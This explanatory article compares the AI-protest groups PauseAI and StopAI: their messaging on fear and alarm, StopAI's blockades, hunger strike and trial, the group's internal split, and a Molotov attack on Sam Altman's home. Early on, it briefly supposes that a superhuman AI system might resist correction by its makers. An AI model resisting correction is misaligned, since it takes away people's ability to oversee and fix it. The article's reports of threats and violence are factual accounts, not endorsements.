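# How PauseAI and StopAI differ on emotional and confrontational AI protest

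## PauseAI's first protests and its rules on showing fear, 2023 to 2024

PauseAI and StopAI are protest groups that want companies to stop building AI systems smarter than people. PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and keeps its protests within the law. StopAI, which former PauseAI participants started in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience, meaning its members openly break laws without violence and accept arrest. The groups mostly agree about the danger but disagree about how people who believe in it should talk and behave in public. PauseAI was the first to write down its position.

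The danger is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system would do what people want, and a system more capable than its makers might resist correction. Competition pushes each company to go ahead anyway. Experts disagree about how serious this risk is. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three "godfathers" of deep learning, have said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction (Gordon, 2024, *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, TIME). The third, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought people were exploiting fear of the technology.

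### From an open letter to thirteen countries

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their largest systems for six months. The letter had more than 27,000 signatures by late May, according to PauseAI (2023). Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch database engineer who ran a software firm, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May. He had put his job on hold to start it, according to PauseAI's *About Us*.

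Meindertsma wanted a longer pause than the letter did. In his Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), he called for a halt to the largest models until developers could make them "provably safe". When Greenberg pressed him on the phrase, Meindertsma admitted that he could not define it exactly and was not convinced that anyone could build such a system. He defended the pause by arguing that governments can lift it, whereas nobody can take back a superhuman AI.

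PauseAI says it held its first protest on 23 May 2023, outside a Microsoft office in Brussels. It chose the site because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The seven protesters wanted governments, and the EU in particular, to hold a summit on AI risk and pause development. Meindertsma recalled that a Politico journalist talked with them for half an hour and then described them fairly, as a ragtag group of worried people.

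A week later the nonprofit Center for AI Safety issued a 22-word statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, according to The Next Web's *AI poses 'risk of extinction,' warn European tech luminaries* (2023). PauseAI had wanted companies to admit the risk, and some of their leaders had now done so, though nothing suggests that the seven-person protest in Brussels led to the statement.

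Protests in the United States followed in September 2023, when Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked at a think tank and would later lead PauseAI US, brought 25 people to Meta's San Francisco building. In October, PauseAI and its collaborators held a protest they billed in *TOMORROW* as the largest yet on AI safety. Elmore counted seven protests around the world, all aimed at the upcoming AI summit in Britain. Members gathered outside the summit in November, at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024, and in thirteen countries in May 2024, a week before a second summit in Seoul. The crowds stayed small, with about 20 people at the May protest outside the British technology ministry in London.

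In April 2024, Meindertsma told Greenberg that journalists had covered the first protests well but some later ones hardly at all, and he worried that the story would become boring. PauseAI could try to grow or to stage more striking protests, and Meindertsma said it was concentrating on growth.

### Emotion, alarm, confrontation and moral blame

People who call a protest "emotional" or "extreme" may mean any of four things. The first is *emotion*, the fear, grief or anger a speaker openly shows. At the London protest Tara Steele, a freelance writer who had seen demand for her work fall, told Gordon that it was "kind of just sad, emotionally". The second is *alarm*, how likely and how near a speaker says disaster is. In its Brussels press release PauseAI claimed that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI will end humanity, and asked whether readers would board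 a plane with those odds.

*Confrontation* means obstructing, interrupting or shouting at a target, legally or not. Protesters in London were mildly confrontational when they chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" at a ministry. StopAI's later blockades were much more confrontational. *Moral blame* means saying that named people or a company's staff are doing wrong. For example, Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student who spoke in London, accused AI companies of stealing other people's work and said they had "proven that they cannot be trusted".

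A message can be alarming without being confrontational or visibly emotional. In its appeal for the May 2024 protests, PauseAI (2024) warned of "potentially world-ending AI models". Yet it addressed the companies almost with sympathy, granting that many people there were frightened of AI themselves and were "locked in a race". Meindertsma could also raise alarm without visible emotion. An article on existential risk by Barten and Meindertsma opens in the even tone of a policy brief, citing the scientists and politicians who had already acknowledged the problem.

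### Meindertsma on his own fear

Meindertsma has been less reserved about his own fear. In June 2023 he told Euronews (2023) that he was "quite scared". He most feared that AI could find unknown flaws in software and shut down power grids or weapons systems.

Meindertsma told Greenberg more about his feelings in April 2024. For about seven years, he said, AI safety had been an interesting abstraction to him, a problem that would not arise in his lifetime and that somebody else would fix. Around the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, he began to believe that it could arise soon, and he cried every few days for perhaps two months. He later called this grief and compared it to a diagnosis that a patient has to accept. Greenberg said his own worry felt more like anxiety, the sense that something *might* be lost, while Meindertsma said he mostly felt sadness. Meindertsma was also frustrated with people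 who believed in the risk but did not act like it.

Meindertsma suggested a reason for this when talking with a psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety: the field attracts people who can think about terrible things without feeling bad, and the same ability keeps them from taking the danger personally. He said that he too sometimes had to stick his head in the sand to function.

PauseAI's founder concluded from his own experience that people act once they believe in the risk emotionally as well as intellectually. But others process the same facts differently. Greenberg, for example, took the risk seriously while still finding it mostly abstract.

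### The written rules

PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* tells members to "Show our emotions." PauseAI says its members are worried, angry and eager to act, and that "seeing emotions gives others the permission to feel emotions". It also argues that listeners will not take in a message whose delivery does not match its content, so a calm warning of possible extinction is hard to believe.

The page has no date. An undated copy of PauseAI's *Theory of Change* contains a rougher wording of the rule, with one sentence breaking off where the justification should be ("And we need these emotions to"). Another version of *Theory of Change* applies the idea to politicians, who PauseAI believes lack "emotional internalization" as well as information. PauseAI's *Growth strategy* similarly advises members to share personal stories and feelings because people connect with people.

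The *Communication Strategy* is stricter about alarm. Members should not say that AI *will* take over, or that human-level AI will arrive in a given number of years. They should say that there is a significant chance of things going wrong soon, and point to expert surveys. However, they may not play down the danger. Some AI policy organisations hide how worried they are to protect their credibility, and PauseAI argues that if every group did so, nobody would be left to tell the truth. Members should also offer hope, for instance by noting that countries have already banned ozone-destroying chemicals and blinding laser weapons. A later guide for spokespeople, PauseAI's *Core messaging and talking points*, sets a minimum that every representative must be able to explain.

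On its values page, also undated, PauseAI promises not to "sugarcoat our message to make it more palatable". It also tells members to be "extra careful to not look crazy", since outsiders often dismiss their concerns as crazy, and recommends mentioning how many members have technical backgrounds.

PauseAI's code of conduct for protesters is probably the oldest of these texts. The page for the May 2023 Brussels protest links to one, though PauseAI may have reworded it since. Protesters pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression, offensive language and derogatory remarks. They also pledge to obey the law and to follow police instructions that do not conflict with their rights or safety. The last of the eight pledges, "Action over doom", commits them to constructive dialogue and a hopeful atmosphere.

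PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* explains the theory behind the advice. It was probably written later in 2023, since it refers to May 2023 as very recent. It attributes disbelief partly to normalcy bias, the tendency to expect life to go on as usual even in a disaster, as when people shut down their computers before leaving the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. It also says that denial protects people from thinking about their own deaths, and that those who get past it may feel powerless, as after a cancer diagnosis. "As I'm writing this, I'm feeling stressed and anxious," the author writes, adding that such stress can motivate or paralyse. The article recommends responding with action, such as writing a letter, going to a protest or giving money.

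Explaining why people might deny a real danger does not show that the danger is real, and a sceptic could offer a similar psychological explanation for why people predict doom. The author concedes that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong, and asks readers to be patient with people who point this out. But the author also says AI researchers resist largely because it is hard to admit that their own work is dangerous, which is a poor reply to someone like LeCun, who gives arguments.

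PauseAI's rules are mostly compatible with each other. A protester can be visibly furious without insulting anyone or blocking a door, and can say both "I am frightened" and "nobody knows the odds."

PauseAI's rules are harder to apply to hopelessness. PauseAI tells members to show what they feel and never to censor themselves for tactical reasons, yet a member who feels despair is supposed to help create a hopeful atmosphere. In practice, members may show fear and anger, but not the grief that Meindertsma went through in 2023. The rules also leave unclear how upset a person may look before seeming crazy, so a software engineer crying on the pavement follows one page and arguably breaks another.

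### Elmore's case for protest

Grief led Meindertsma to protest, whereas Elmore turned to it after seeing opinion polls. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024, she said AI safety people had long avoided the public because they assumed it would not understand. Polls after the open letter then showed wide support for regulation, and she decided public campaigning was the obvious next move.

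She had defended that decision in October 2023 in a long exchange with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. The forum user jacobjacob brought the two together in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Elmore recalled that she first cried about AI safety when she saw those polls, and that it was from joy. Her main argument was that anyone can understand a protest. Passers-by see at once that some people find something unacceptable, which a blog post weighing pros and cons does not get across. She also argued that people expect anyone who knows of a threat to the whole world to be out on the streets, so the absence of protesters had been confusing.

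Miles took a sign reading "Careful Now" to the Meta protest, partly because he could think of no other message he fully endorsed that would fit on a sign. Shouting for a policy felt almost dishonest to him when he thought it had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. He also feared that shouting leads campaigners to express more confidence than they have, and eventually to feel that confident.

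Elmore answered that a slogan can be true without being specific. "Pause AI" leaves out the length and mechanism of the pause, but it points in a direction she was sure of and moves the burden of proof onto the developers. She did not much mind leaving people with a picture of AI tilted towards its dangers, since she was there to talk about the worst of them. She also believed that people can switch between campaigning and careful reasoning without corrupting their own thinking, and said that rationalists were "often quite paranoid about this".

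By the end of the exchange, Miles accepted that a pause would be better than no pause. He was less sure that *advocating* one would help, and he did not want to do it himself, though he wanted somebody to. His point about self-persuasion still stands, because Elmore answered it mainly by saying she was confident that she could manage the switch. PauseAI's rule about emphasising uncertainty partly addresses his point, provided that members remember the rule when they speak at protests.

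Elmore was cautious about confrontation. She told The Inside View that PauseAI would have "no disruptions", because the first group in the field should be "unimpeachable". But she did not think disruption was always wrong. Her model was PETA, the animal rights group known for outrageous stunts, which she thought shifted people's sense of what is acceptable to do to animals even as they said they couldn't stand the group. She could imagine a more radical organisation doing the same for AI. Social scientists call it a radical flank effect when a movement's extreme groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones.

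Elmore was bolder about moral blame. OpenAI's staff had high pay, interesting work and their friends' admiration, and she thought protesters could take away some of that admiration. The interviewer doubted it and expected the staff would only get angry. Elmore agreed that her disapproval would not outweigh such a job, but thought it might sway people who were undecided about taking one. Her approach was harsher than PauseAI's sympathetic words to frightened companies "locked in a race", and her criticism of AI company staff later grew sharper. With strangers, she toned down her warnings. She generally did not claim that AI would kill everyone, because building something powerful that nobody can control seemed bad enough to her, and most people readily agreed.

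### Does visible fear move others to act?

Meindertsma suggested to Greenberg that if people hear very bad news together with something they can do about it, "maybe they are more likely to actually believe" it. Psychologists have spent decades studying a similar idea, fear appeals, which are messages that stress the harm that will follow if the audience does not act. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 248 samples with about 27,000 participants. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the typical person who saw one ahead of roughly 61% of those who did not. The effect was larger when the message also told people that they could do something about the threat. That supports PauseAI's habit of ending on an action, although much of the research concerns health, where the action (a vaccination, say) protects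 the person who takes it, and writing to a member of parliament about superintelligence offers no such assurance.

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about present harms. This supports PauseAI's practice of campaigning on both at once, but people who express concern in a survey may not turn up at a protest.

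Both studies examined alarm by varying what a message claimed, whereas PauseAI's rule, "Show our emotions", is about how the messenger looks and sounds. To test that rule, someone would have to give the same words to a calm speaker and a tearful one, then count how many of each speaker's listeners wrote the letter.

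## StopAI's split from PauseAI, its blockades and its trial, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024 Elmore imagined a more radical organisation working alongside PauseAI, and within months StopAI had formed. Its co-founder Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician, had been campaigning under the name No AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is generally smarter than a person, and campaigners fear it would quickly lead to superintelligence. On 12 February 2024 PauseAI US and Kirchner held a joint protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices. PauseAI US later stressed, in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that it had done most of the organising and that the protest was lawful.

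Guido Reichstadter, StopAI's other main founder, was a jeweller with a degree in physics and mathematics, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that in 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change in Miami, then spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He later left his two teenage children in Miami and moved to Oakland to campaign against AI.

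PauseAI's members were debating on the group's Discord server whether to hold sit-ins at AI companies. Its leaders told Wired around the time of the May 2024 protests that they were not considering sit-ins, according to Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*. Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to go ahead. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI gave a milder account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, saying that its leadership "did not allow" the pair to do anything illegal, so they founded StopAI. Kirchner and his allies thought PauseAI's protests were too polite for the emergency they saw. The accounts agree that the quarrel was about breaking the law, and differ mainly on whether the founders walked out or Elmore threw them out.

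### Why StopAI breaks the law

PauseAI wants to halt the largest models until somebody can show that they are safe. StopAI argues in its undated *Stop AI Proposal* that no experiment could prove that a system smarter than people will stay safe forever, so governments should ban such systems permanently. It also wants a new federal AI agency whose members must already believe that controlling such a system is impossible. PauseAI's Meindertsma also doubted that safety could be proven, though he left the question open, so the groups are closer than their names suggest.

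StopAI also wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, and to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It would begin by outlawing neural networks trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly GPT-4's total, and then lower the limit to 10¹². The second figure looks like a mistake, because StopAI compares it with the power of IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson's power was measured in calculations per second, whereas a training limit is a total number of calculations. An ordinary laptop can do 10¹² calculations in seconds, so the rule would outlaw almost every neural network in use. StopAI accepts that moving fast could cause "infrastructure collapse" and considers that better than extinction.

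StopAI argues for acting at once because campaigners who expect AGI in two years lose little if it takes ten, whereas the opposite mistake could kill everyone. It reasons that a criminal record hardly matters compared with that risk. This is a good argument for urgency, but it does not show that a blockade is more likely than a letter to prevent the disaster.

StopAI drew on the political scientist Gene Sharp, whose *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973) catalogues tactics such as sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment". Remmelt Ellen, one of the group's organisers, described the plan in October 2024. On 21 October members would sit at the gate of OpenAI's office on Florida Street until the police arrested them, and they would return after each release until a judge kept them in custody. At trial they would plead the necessity defence, the argument that a crime was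 justified because it was needed to prevent a greater harm. Ellen thought that if this worked, they might be free to go on blocking AI offices and data centres indefinitely.

Ellen did not expect a few people at a gate to stop AI by themselves. He hoped they would be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention. Many other communities would then have to restrict the data, labour and hardware that AI companies need. The *Stop AI Proposal* is more optimistic and claims that a small group could stop AGI "very easily" by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres.

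The same document also relies on a mass movement. StopAI cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth on peaceful campaigns to overthrow tyrannical governments, which very often succeeded once 3.5% of the population took an active part. That would be about 12 million people in the United States, while StopAI's press conferences have drawn about 20. The research also concerns revolutions, whereas StopAI wants a law. To make the research apply, the group calls the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI, but adds that it would prefer "amicable relationships" with officials.

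### "We're all gonna die"

PauseAI tells members not to say that AI *will* take over. StopAI's announcement of the October 2024 blockade put the chance of AGI causing human extinction above 99%, on the grounds that nobody could prove AGI would stay safe. Ellen conceded that this was a leap. A lack of proof that something is safe makes the danger unknown rather than nearly certain.

In a longer argument, Ellen claimed that machines able to maintain themselves would need conditions deadly to people, such as extreme temperatures. The versions best at securing those conditions would multiply, and no control system could catch every harmful side effect. Given enough time, he concluded, extinction becomes almost certain. One critic answered that failures in semiconductor factories do not accumulate until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice and correct errors. Ellen replied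 that factories cannot harm people too badly while they depend on human workers, and that self-sustaining AI would no longer have that restraint. His reply identifies one safeguard that would disappear, but his 99% figure also requires all the others to fail.

Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher who leads PauseAI's British group, respected the protesters for acting but strongly wished they would drop the figure. He pointed out that even their natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say they broadly agreed with StopAI, but not that extinction was certain. Others complained that the exclamation marks, capital letters and confident numbers made StopAI look like cranks, and one critic said the same of the theory behind them. Ellen accepted much of the advice about style, but thought people should look for a false premise or a faulty step rather than rely on a general impression of crankiness.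 Another participant noted that British climate groups had gone beyond the scientific consensus on extinction without obviously suffering for it.

By July 2025 StopAI was quoting lower odds of extinction. In a press release, Stop AI (2025) cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which it read as giving a 19% chance of extinction, and Hinton's view that survival was about "fifty fifty". The headline, "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", left out this uncertainty.

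StopAI's members have also disagreed about timing. Ellen's 99% figure referred to the long run, and he thought the announcement's suggestion of AGI within a year made no sense. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired City College of San Francisco teacher who joined the blockades, told reporters in November 2025 that she and her co-defendants saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", according to KQED. Apart from the dates, a speaker at a PauseAI protest could have said the same.

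The two groups are hard to tell apart in how they show emotion. Kaufmyn said that the StopAI protesters had decided to act "with heavy hearts and fear". Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that Reichstadter was at times close to tears at a press conference in 2026. Both would fit PauseAI's advice to "Show our emotions".

### Blockades, interruptions and a hunger strike

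StopAI began blocking OpenAI's doors in autumn 2024, and by the following February some of its members were facing charges. On 22 February 2025 Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles of OpenAI's headquarters. Kirchner used a bullhorn to invite everyone present to join "this act of civil disobedience". He told KQED that month that OpenAI was "literally building Skynet in there", a reference to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. PauseAI's advice about not looking crazy is meant to prevent remarks like this.

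It was a Saturday and the offices were closed. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), police told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters stayed, and officers cut the chain. Transformer reported three arrests.

StopAI also confronted people who share many of its fears. In the same month, a StopAI protester jumped on stage at Effective Altruism Global, a conference of the movement that funds much AI safety work. The speaker was Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs a trust that helps oversee Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The protester called Shah a "fucking murderer" and insulted the audience. In April, another protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio. Even if shouting at a speaker is legal, both interruptions would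 have broken PauseAI's rule against verbal aggression.

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk and call for an end to AI development. "None of these companies have a right to do what they're doing," he told Wilkins (*Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*). Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began parallel strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors, The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported, while Sheremet carried on. Amodei never responded, and Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days because, he said, his body "was beginning to shut down".

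PauseAI discourages hunger strikes, even though fasting on a pavement is legal and blocks nobody. One commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy* thought the strike could be meant either to force Anthropic to act or to attract attention, and expected it to do neither. It didn't force Anthropic to act, but it did attract reporters in San Francisco, which most of StopAI's events have not done.

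### The trial

StopAI wanted a trial. Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn readily admitted blocking OpenAI's doors and planned to use the proceedings for publicity. The group predicted that the trial would be the first time in history that "a jury of normal people" considered the threat of extinction from AI.

Courts generally accept a necessity defence only if the danger was imminent, the defendant had no adequate lawful alternative and the crime could reasonably be expected to help. StopAI sincerely believed that extinction was close, but the defence also gave it a legal reason to say so. PauseAI does not plan to argue necessity, so it can say that nobody knows the odds of extinction without weakening a legal defence. StopAI's blockade of a closed office on a Saturday was also hard to present as a way of preventing harm.

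California precedent was discouraging, because a state appeal court had rejected a necessity defense in an animal rights trespass case, according to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. The court left activists a narrower argument, that someone who believes in good faith that necessity makes an action legal may lack the specific intent that some charges require, including trespass with intent to interfere with a business. The defendant in that case had obtained legal opinions beforehand that the plan was lawful.

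In November 2025 a member of the defence team climbed on stage during Sam Altman's appearance at a San Francisco theatre and served him with a subpoena. Reichstadter wanted Altman to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Altman's lawyers fought the subpoena, and a court quashed it in December.

Kirchner, who had just left StopAI after allegedly assaulting a fellow member, missed a hearing on 21 November, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Reichstadter went back to OpenAI on 4 December, apparently in breach of a court order, and police took him to jail. Kaufmyn was the first of the defendants to stand trial in San Francisco.

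The San Francisco District Attorney announced her conviction on 9 June 2026. Jurors found her guilty of all four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF that the judge, Michael Begert, then dismissed the interference charge "because of first amendment issues" (*Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve about seven, and to fines that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

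Kaufmyn's lawyer had planned to argue necessity, but neither Gazetteer SF nor the District Attorney says whether Begert let the jury consider it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for warning about AI, testified as an expert, so the jurors probably heard something about the danger, but the prosecutor praised the jurors for staying "focused on the facts of the case and the governing law". The jury convicted Kaufmyn, who said the verdict "really made me disappointed in humans".

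Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August. She was probably the first person to serve a jail sentence for protesting against AI development. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* introduced her as probably the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had already been held in jail in December. Speaking from jail, Kaufmyn warned that AI might kill everyone but spent longer on surveillance, lost jobs and the war in Gaza. She also blamed the companies' chief executives personally, saying "They don't care about us."

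Neither Gazetteer SF nor Democracy Now! reports an outcome for the charges against Reichstadter or Kirchner. Reichstadter was free by the time of Kaufmyn's trial and spoke in her support outside City Hall, but Kirchner was still missing.

Kaufmyn said StopAI was already shifting its focus from AI executives to San Francisco's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". PauseAI had lobbied politicians from the start.

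### Does disruption help?

StopAI's favourite precedent is Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and fuel depots. The *Stop AI Proposal* says the group forced Britain to stop issuing new oil and gas licences, though far less than 1% of the population actively supported it. But the Labour Party had already promised to end new licences when it won the 2024 election, and it is hard to establish how much the blockades influenced that promise. Just Stop Oil (2025) dates its last action to 26 April 2025.

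There is better evidence for a radical flank effect. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown also tended to identify more with the moderate group. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, so something else that week could have contributed.

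*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group, and the researchers varied whether the movement also had a radical wing and what that wing was like. When the radicals used extreme tactics, the moderates seemed more reasonable and gained support. Radical demands alone had no such effect. On that evidence, StopAI's blockades would help PauseAI more than StopAI's demand for a permanent ban would.

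However, the findings may not apply to AI. Millions of people had heard of Just Stop Oil, whereas Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend StopAI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial. A radical group can hardly make a moderate one look reasonable to people who have never heard of either. People also need to be able to tell the groups apart. The experiments described each group separately, but Goldman introduced PauseAI and StopAI to Fortune's readers as "two anti-AI groups with similar names". Both studies also measured support for moderate groups, and passing a law against superintelligence would take much more than that.

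## The quarrel inside StopAI over frightening messages and the debate about violence, November 2025 to April 2026

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of a reported threat from Sam Kirchner, StopAI's co-founder. Kirchner had just fallen out with the rest of StopAI, partly over how frightening its message should be. The reported threat made it more important to PauseAI that people could tell the two groups apart.

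### Kirchner's last week in StopAI

Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko, joined StopAI in June 2025 and moved into a house with three of its core members. "We get into arguments, we fight," he said that October in an interview for KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026). He blamed stress and said they agreed on little apart from the goal. UnHerd reported that Guido Reichstadter had left in August amid internal disputes, but StopAI later said it had removed him.

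The members elected Hall leader on 28 October. On 16 November, Kirchner argued with the others at a planning meeting about the wording of messages for a coming demonstration. Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn said the meeting broke down and Kirchner left, saying he would go ahead with his idea alone. That evening, according to Hall, Kirchner demanded access to StopAI's money. Hall refused because he worried about what Kirchner might buy, and Kirchner allegedly punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault but went with Hall to hospital, where staff checked him for concussion.

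Hall said Kirchner was apologetic the next morning, but frustrated with the movement's slow progress. He recalled Kirchner telling him, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Hall is the only source for the remark, and reporters could not reach Kirchner. StopAI said that Kirchner accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. The group expelled him, and members called the police to report their concerns, but said the call had no result.

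In its statement, StopAI said only that Hall feared Kirchner might get a weapon. Some reports went further. Transformer wrote that Hall had stopped Kirchner from trying to buy weapons, and City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, wrote that Kirchner wanted the money for a weapon.

Just before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of StopAI. After he missed that day's court hearing, members went to his home in West Oakland. The door was unlocked and his phone and laptop were inside, but his bicycle and camping gear were gone. The members alerted the police again and warned the large AI companies.

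Shortly before 11 a.m., the police received an emergency call about a man threatening to hurt people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its employees to remove their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with its logo. Techdirt reported that callers said Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". StopAI said it knew of no specific threat, and a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff that there was no sign of "active threat activity". City Journal said it was unclear whether Kirchner was the man making threats near the offices.

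In December the police were still looking for Kirchner and warned that he might be armed. Kaufmyn thought he was probably camping somewhere. Goldman reported in April 2026 that Kirchner was still missing, and he had not reappeared by Kaufmyn's trial that June.

### How much to frighten people

Kirchner wanted StopAI's message to be as bleak as his beliefs. KALW recorded one protest outside OpenAI where members dressed as robots and as grim reapers, with the group's name on their scythes in dripping-blood lettering. Kirchner told the crowd that anyone found guilty of trying to build superintelligence should stand trial for "the attempted murder of everybody on Earth". He was also open about his own fear, telling an interviewer that protecting loved ones was "the primary emotional thing driving us". Friends said he often talked about AI killing his sister.

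Hall took the danger just as seriously. He said a superintelligence would care about human politics roughly as much as people care about a conflict between two anthills. But he thought "when people get too scared they just kind of shut down". He wanted StopAI to tell people that a better future was still possible, and suggested a global general strike before AI had taken so many jobs that strikes no longer worked. Hall thought his opposition to the gloomier messages had made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared".

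Hall's position was close to PauseAI's approach of offering people hope and something to do, although a global general strike is a lot to ask of frightened people. Hall's own hope came from his Catholic faith and his belief that God wanted humanity to succeed. He acknowledged that others in the group sometimes despaired.

Phoebe Sorgen sympathised with Kirchner, because as a young woman she had protested against nuclear proliferation and become deeply depressed when people were indifferent. But her advice was more practical. She told him to tone it down and take a breath, because StopAI would need mass support.

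Émile Torres is a philosopher who has appeared on StopAI's podcast and worn its T-shirt. Earlier in 2025, according to Transformer, Torres said nobody should be surprised if effective altruists began talking about "the use of force, military strikes, or targeted killings" to prevent AGI. Torres mostly blamed the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Within months, people were worrying about violence from Kirchner, a founder of the group Torres supported. Torres denounced Kirchner's alleged actions.

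Remmelt Ellen, by then an adviser to StopAI, objected to predicting dates for human extinction. "Stop with the 'AGI may kill us all by 2027' shit please," he wrote on X after Kirchner disappeared. He argued that someone who thinks there are only two years left might turn to violence, and that people will ridicule the campaigners if the date passes. The risk of violence would remain even if the forecast were correct. Ellen could drop the date more easily than Kirchner because his own argument concerned the long run. He also said he felt responsible for not noticing that Kirchner might act as he allegedly did.

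StopAI moved towards Hall's position. Kaufmyn told UnHerd that the group wanted to be honest about the stakes, "but we don't want the message to be all doom". Members began talking more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. Activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion mentored them in "regenerative culture", their term for building healthy relationships through mutual care.

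For its last public event of 2025, StopAI held "A Vigil for Humanity" at San Francisco City Hall. Members carried lanterns, warned of extinction and prayed for the safety of everyone, including AI company employees, whose lives they called "sacred and important too". They still said those employees were pursuing something dangerous, but the prayers were a considerable change from the insults of earlier that year.

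PauseAI US responded to the November lockdown by stressing that it had not worked with StopAI since StopAI's founding. It said its aim was "to deliver a moral message, never a threat". Its organisers turn away signs with words or images that might suggest violence, such as blood, and assign a volunteer to keep the pavement clear, it said. Those rules would have excluded the scythes carried by StopAI's protesters dressed as reapers.

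StopAI disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms", then told him that, as far as it knew, he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". It ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader thought this inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared that he might attack them.

### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. It started a small fire on the driveway gate and injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, after he went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly threw a chair at the door and threatened to burn the building down. According to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), he was allegedly carrying a document called "Your Last Warning" that advocated killing Altman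 and other AI executives and investors, and listed addresses. The document also discussed "our impending extinction", according to the criminal complaint quoted in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

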